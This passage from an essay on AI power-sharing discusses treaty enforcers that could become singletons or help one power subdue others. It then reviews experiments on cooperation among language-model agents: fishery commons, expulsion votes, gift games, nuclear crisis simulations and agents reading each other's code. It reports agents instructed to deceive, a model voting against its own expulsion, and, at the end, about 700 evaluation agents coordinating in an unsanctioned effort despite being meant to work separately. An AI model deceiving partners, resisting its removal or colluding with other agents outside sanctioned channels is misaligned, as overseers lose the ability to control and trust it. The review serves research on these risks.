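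A balance of power can't fully prevent this, because any enforcer strong enough to save a member from the others is also strong enough to help that member subdue them. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the stronger side always wins a fight. To protect the weakest from the other two, the enforcer needs a power of more than 6, because its power and the weakest member's must together exceed 9. If its power is 7, the three members can still overpower it together, with 12 against 7, but the enforcer and the weakest member could also conquer the other two, with 10 against 9.

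The members therefore have to rely on the enforcer's design. They could build it only to block forbidden acts, so that it can switch off a weapons factory but can't run one. They could require several members to approve any use of force, although a guilty member might then withhold its approval. They could also keep its code short enough for all of them to check. Each limit makes abuse harder but leaves more breaches that the enforcer can't stop. In the 2026 scenario, even the three AIs that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely sure it has the goals they tried to give it.

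An enforcer's values can drift too. If it learns, it may slowly come to interpret the treaty differently, and because it is the strongest agent in the world, nobody may be able to correct it. An enforcer that never changes avoids this drift, but it will apply the original treaty to weapons and minds that its designers never imagined.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how long the arrangement is supposed to last. Suppose an enforcer has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and works perfectly forever if it doesn't. Without it, the members face a 0.5% yearly risk of breakdown. For the first 21 years, they are more likely to keep sharing power without the enforcer. After a century, their chance of still sharing power is 90% if they adopted the enforcer and about 61% if they didn't. Actors planning for centuries should therefore accept a fairly large risk at the start to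 avoid a small one every year. They should also spend a long time testing the enforcer first, since a ten-year delay carries only about a 5% risk of breakdown.

An enforcer that nobody can resist is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it leaves almost every decision to the members. The merged actor produced by a values handshake is also a singleton. Under an enforcer, the original actors still exist, run their own regions and can notice when something goes wrong. After a handshake, they no longer exist as separate actors, and their values remain only as terms in the merged actor's utility function.

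By Meng and colleagues' standard for rulers, a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt whoever breaks it. A merged agent does not meet this standard, because nobody is left who could hurt it. It may still divide the benefits of power fairly, for example by devoting half of the world to each founder's values under a constitution that forbids it to change the proportion. But it is better described as a singleton with a constitution, whose founders shared power only when they wrote its goals.

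The founders could keep some real power by merging only partly. They might give the new agent control of weapons and of disputes between regions, keep the rest for themselves, and reserve a right to withdraw. That right would protect them if the agent proved faulty. It would also let a founder in B's position, with 20% after two lost bets, leave whenever it could get more on its own.

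## Experiments with present AI agents

Nobody can experiment on superintelligent actors, but researchers have tested whether present AI agents can keep cooperating in small artificial worlds. Each agent is a language model connected to software that describes a situation to it and carries out its choices. These agents are far from superintelligent, and nobody has established that they mean well. Some researchers told them to maximise their own gains. The experiments can still show how particular mechanisms fail, and whether the cause was selfishness, misunderstanding, poor forecasting or a lack of punishment.

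### Fishing from one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. GovSim tests cooperation through repeated dealings without formal penalties, so an agent can respond to overfishing only by complaining or by overfishing too.

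Small errors can ruin the fishery. If each agent takes 11 tons a month instead of 10, the lake is empty in the fourth month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and on two others with the same arithmetic, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. Each model played each game five times, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the models never succeeded, and the small ones usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

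Poor forecasting seems to have been the main cause. Even a selfish agent should avoid emptying the lake if it wants fish next year, so an early collapse is not evidence of bad intentions. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch alone, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch also kept the resource going for longer.

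The researchers then reminded each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, and groups lasted four months longer on average. They describe this as encouraging agents to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder included the correct number, so it may have helped because the agents no longer had to calculate it rather than because it made them more considerate.

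Talking helped as well. When the researchers prevented it, overuse rose by about a fifth.

In another test, adding a selfish agent also lowered the success rate, from 53% to 33%. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable habits before they were joined by a newcomer instructed to maximise its profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to catch less.

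All the agents in GovSim had equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a variant in which one agent may take everything left in the pool, which is closer to a world where one power is much stronger than its partners.

### Laws and expulsions

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let newer agents make binding laws for the fishery. An agent writes a law as a short computer program, software tests it, and the group votes. A law that passes applies in every later round. It can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that.

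Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each model five times in every condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the fishery lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. A run could meet both criteria even if the group expelled members.

| Fish supply | Groups without laws | Groups with laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75% |
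| Just enough for five | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, though the improvement is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for six comparisons. The laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

In the harshest condition, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round, which feeds four agents but not five. A group without large savings could survive by expelling one member early. Agents often proposed expulsions but almost never approved them. Across the three conditions, they passed 35% of the proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose test results showed who would be expelled. Unlike the junta members in the models discussed earlier, who expel one another whenever they benefit from it, these agents were reluctant to expel anyone even when doing so could have saved the rest of the group.

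The form of the ballot made a large difference. Rehm repeatedly put different versions of one expulsion law to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in some later crisis. The gap remained when voters could read the whole law, and most of them then described the expulsion in their own words, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

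Self-interest also influenced votes. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they expelled someone else, but only 3% of the time when they expelled Qwen itself. Yet adding a single sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. Such a large shift makes it hard to attribute either settled good intentions or settled selfishness to these agents.

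The votes were only part of the problem. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every proposed expulsion took effect, but only 15% of groups avoided starvation. Two other changes each raised the figure to 27.5%. When the agents could reason for longer before deciding, eleven groups succeeded, all by removing members. Eleven also succeeded when they started with a shared treasury of 100 units, and ten of those kept all five members. Well-intentioned powers that built up a common reserve in good years might likewise avoid having to decide whom to sacrifice.

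### Gifts across generations

To last for centuries, cooperation has to survive changes of membership. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests this with a game in which only reputation sustains cooperation. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. They meet in pairs, never with the same partner twice, and one of each pair may give units to the other, who receives double the amount given. The giver can see what its partner gave last time, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the average holding would be 30,720 units if everybody always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

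The poorer half of the agents then leave the game. Their replacements read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. The agents know that only the richer half will survive, so an agent that gives more than the others risks being eliminated.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving grew over the generations in three runs and failed to take hold in the other two. The average gift in the first generation was 50% to 54% of the giver's holdings in the runs where giving grew, and 44% and 47% in the other two. They suspect that giving will fail to take hold in a group that starts below some threshold of generosity, but five runs are too few to locate that threshold.

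The other two models did worse. GPT-4o agents became less trusting, and their holdings, which were small to begin with, fell over the generations in all five runs. One first-generation agent planned to start by giving 20%, while one in the tenth generation planned to start with 6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative overall, and several of their groups grew richer before suffering what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". No agent had to break an agreement for this to happen. Each generation copied and adjusted what had worked for the last one, much as successors might do in a long-lived power-sharing arrangement.

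A lack of punishment may partly explain GPT-4o's decline. In the best Claude run, more generous agents were more likely to survive in six of the ten generations, which suggests that other agents were withholding gifts from the stingy ones. In the best GPT-4o run, this was true in only two generations.

Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a partner's. Claude's groups became richer, although they used this power in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Only Claude's agents, which rarely punished, benefited from the power to do so, as expected of a good deterrent.

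Ten generations is also a short time. If 40 groups each played twelve rounds with a 0.6% risk of breakdown per round, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them broke down. At that same risk, 45% of groups would break down within a hundred rounds. Experiments of this size can reveal that an arrangement is fragile, but they can't establish that it is safe for centuries.

### Simulated nuclear crises

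In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Sometimes an action turned out more violent than the one chosen, and the other side wasn't told that this was an accident.

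The game tests signals, reputations and deterrence, which mostly failed to keep the peace. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once by choice and twice because the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it. When one side took a nuclear action (a show of force or anything stronger), the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

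When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but this record was a poor guide to its behavior at higher stakes. Once it escalated further, it usually went beyond what it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record.

GPT-5.2 changed even more, using nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles the way cooperation unravels when both sides know which round will be the last. But the deadlines came with different stories about the crisis, so Payne can't fully separate their effects.

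Poor forecasting made matters worse. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly taken milder action than it threatened. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

These results are alarming, but they apply only loosely to well-intentioned actors. In these games, one side's gain in territory is always the other's loss, so neither has any reason to value a world the other runs. The instructions described one leader as fond of dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models may have refused to concede partly because they were playing assigned roles and no real lives were at stake. Payne replies that models with the same instructions behaved very differently, so the instructions can't fully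 explain the results. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every pattern, and that newer models may behave differently.

### Reading each other's programs

Actors that can read each other's code could in theory cooperate without trust. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand such code well enough in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They showed a dozen models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

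That is impressive but not good enough for high stakes. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 under the payoffs used earlier, so if inspectors caught 88% of decoy programs, an actor would still gain by showing a decoy whenever a successful one was worth more than about 18. The programs in the test also came from a public library, whereas a hostile actor would write its program to mislead the reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write the programs themselves. All the agents used the same model, Kimi-K2, but had different instructions. Some were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some just to maximise it, and some to deceive the other side when this would help. In each of ten rounds, each agent studied its opponent's previous program and then wrote a new one. The programs could also read each other during play. Each pairing had ten runs of the prisoner's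 dilemma and ten of a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins.

The honest agents lost only a moderate amount to the others, and agents told to deceive gained no large advantage. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. Later programs relied more on the opponent's past behavior, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents settled on simple strategies like tit-for-tat. Much of the cooperation that transparency was supposed to produce therefore came from ordinary reciprocity.

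Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds multiplied. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers, and which of them won would depend on the starting mixture. They calculated these outcomes from short games and did not have agents play out the long run.

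Any failures here came mainly from the aims the researchers had assigned, though it is also harder to write a good program for the coin game. Unlike FairBot, the agents did not prove anything about each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens when any two of eight fixed programs meet. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote some of those proofs.

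### Copies and mixtures

Few of these experiments test whether copies of one model cooperate better than a mixture of models. Vallinder and Hughes used only groups of agents running the same model, and so did GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirms that GovSim's five agents each run their own instance of one model.

Payne's games allow a small comparison between pairs of identical models and pairs of different ones. In a scenario about keeping faith with an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the crisis went well past the first use of nuclear weapons. But GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, so the two copies may have avoided nuclear war because both were cautious, not because they were alike. In a different scenario, two copies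 of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh.

Copies can also have different aims. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner turned one model into both honest partners and deceivers by changing only its instructions. Superintelligent copies that served different countries could also become rivals.

Similar agents can still coordinate very readily. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated on a large scale, although they were supposed to work separately, and that roughly 700 of them joined a single unsanctioned effort. This is evidence that the agents can act together, but it doesn't show that they are benevolent.
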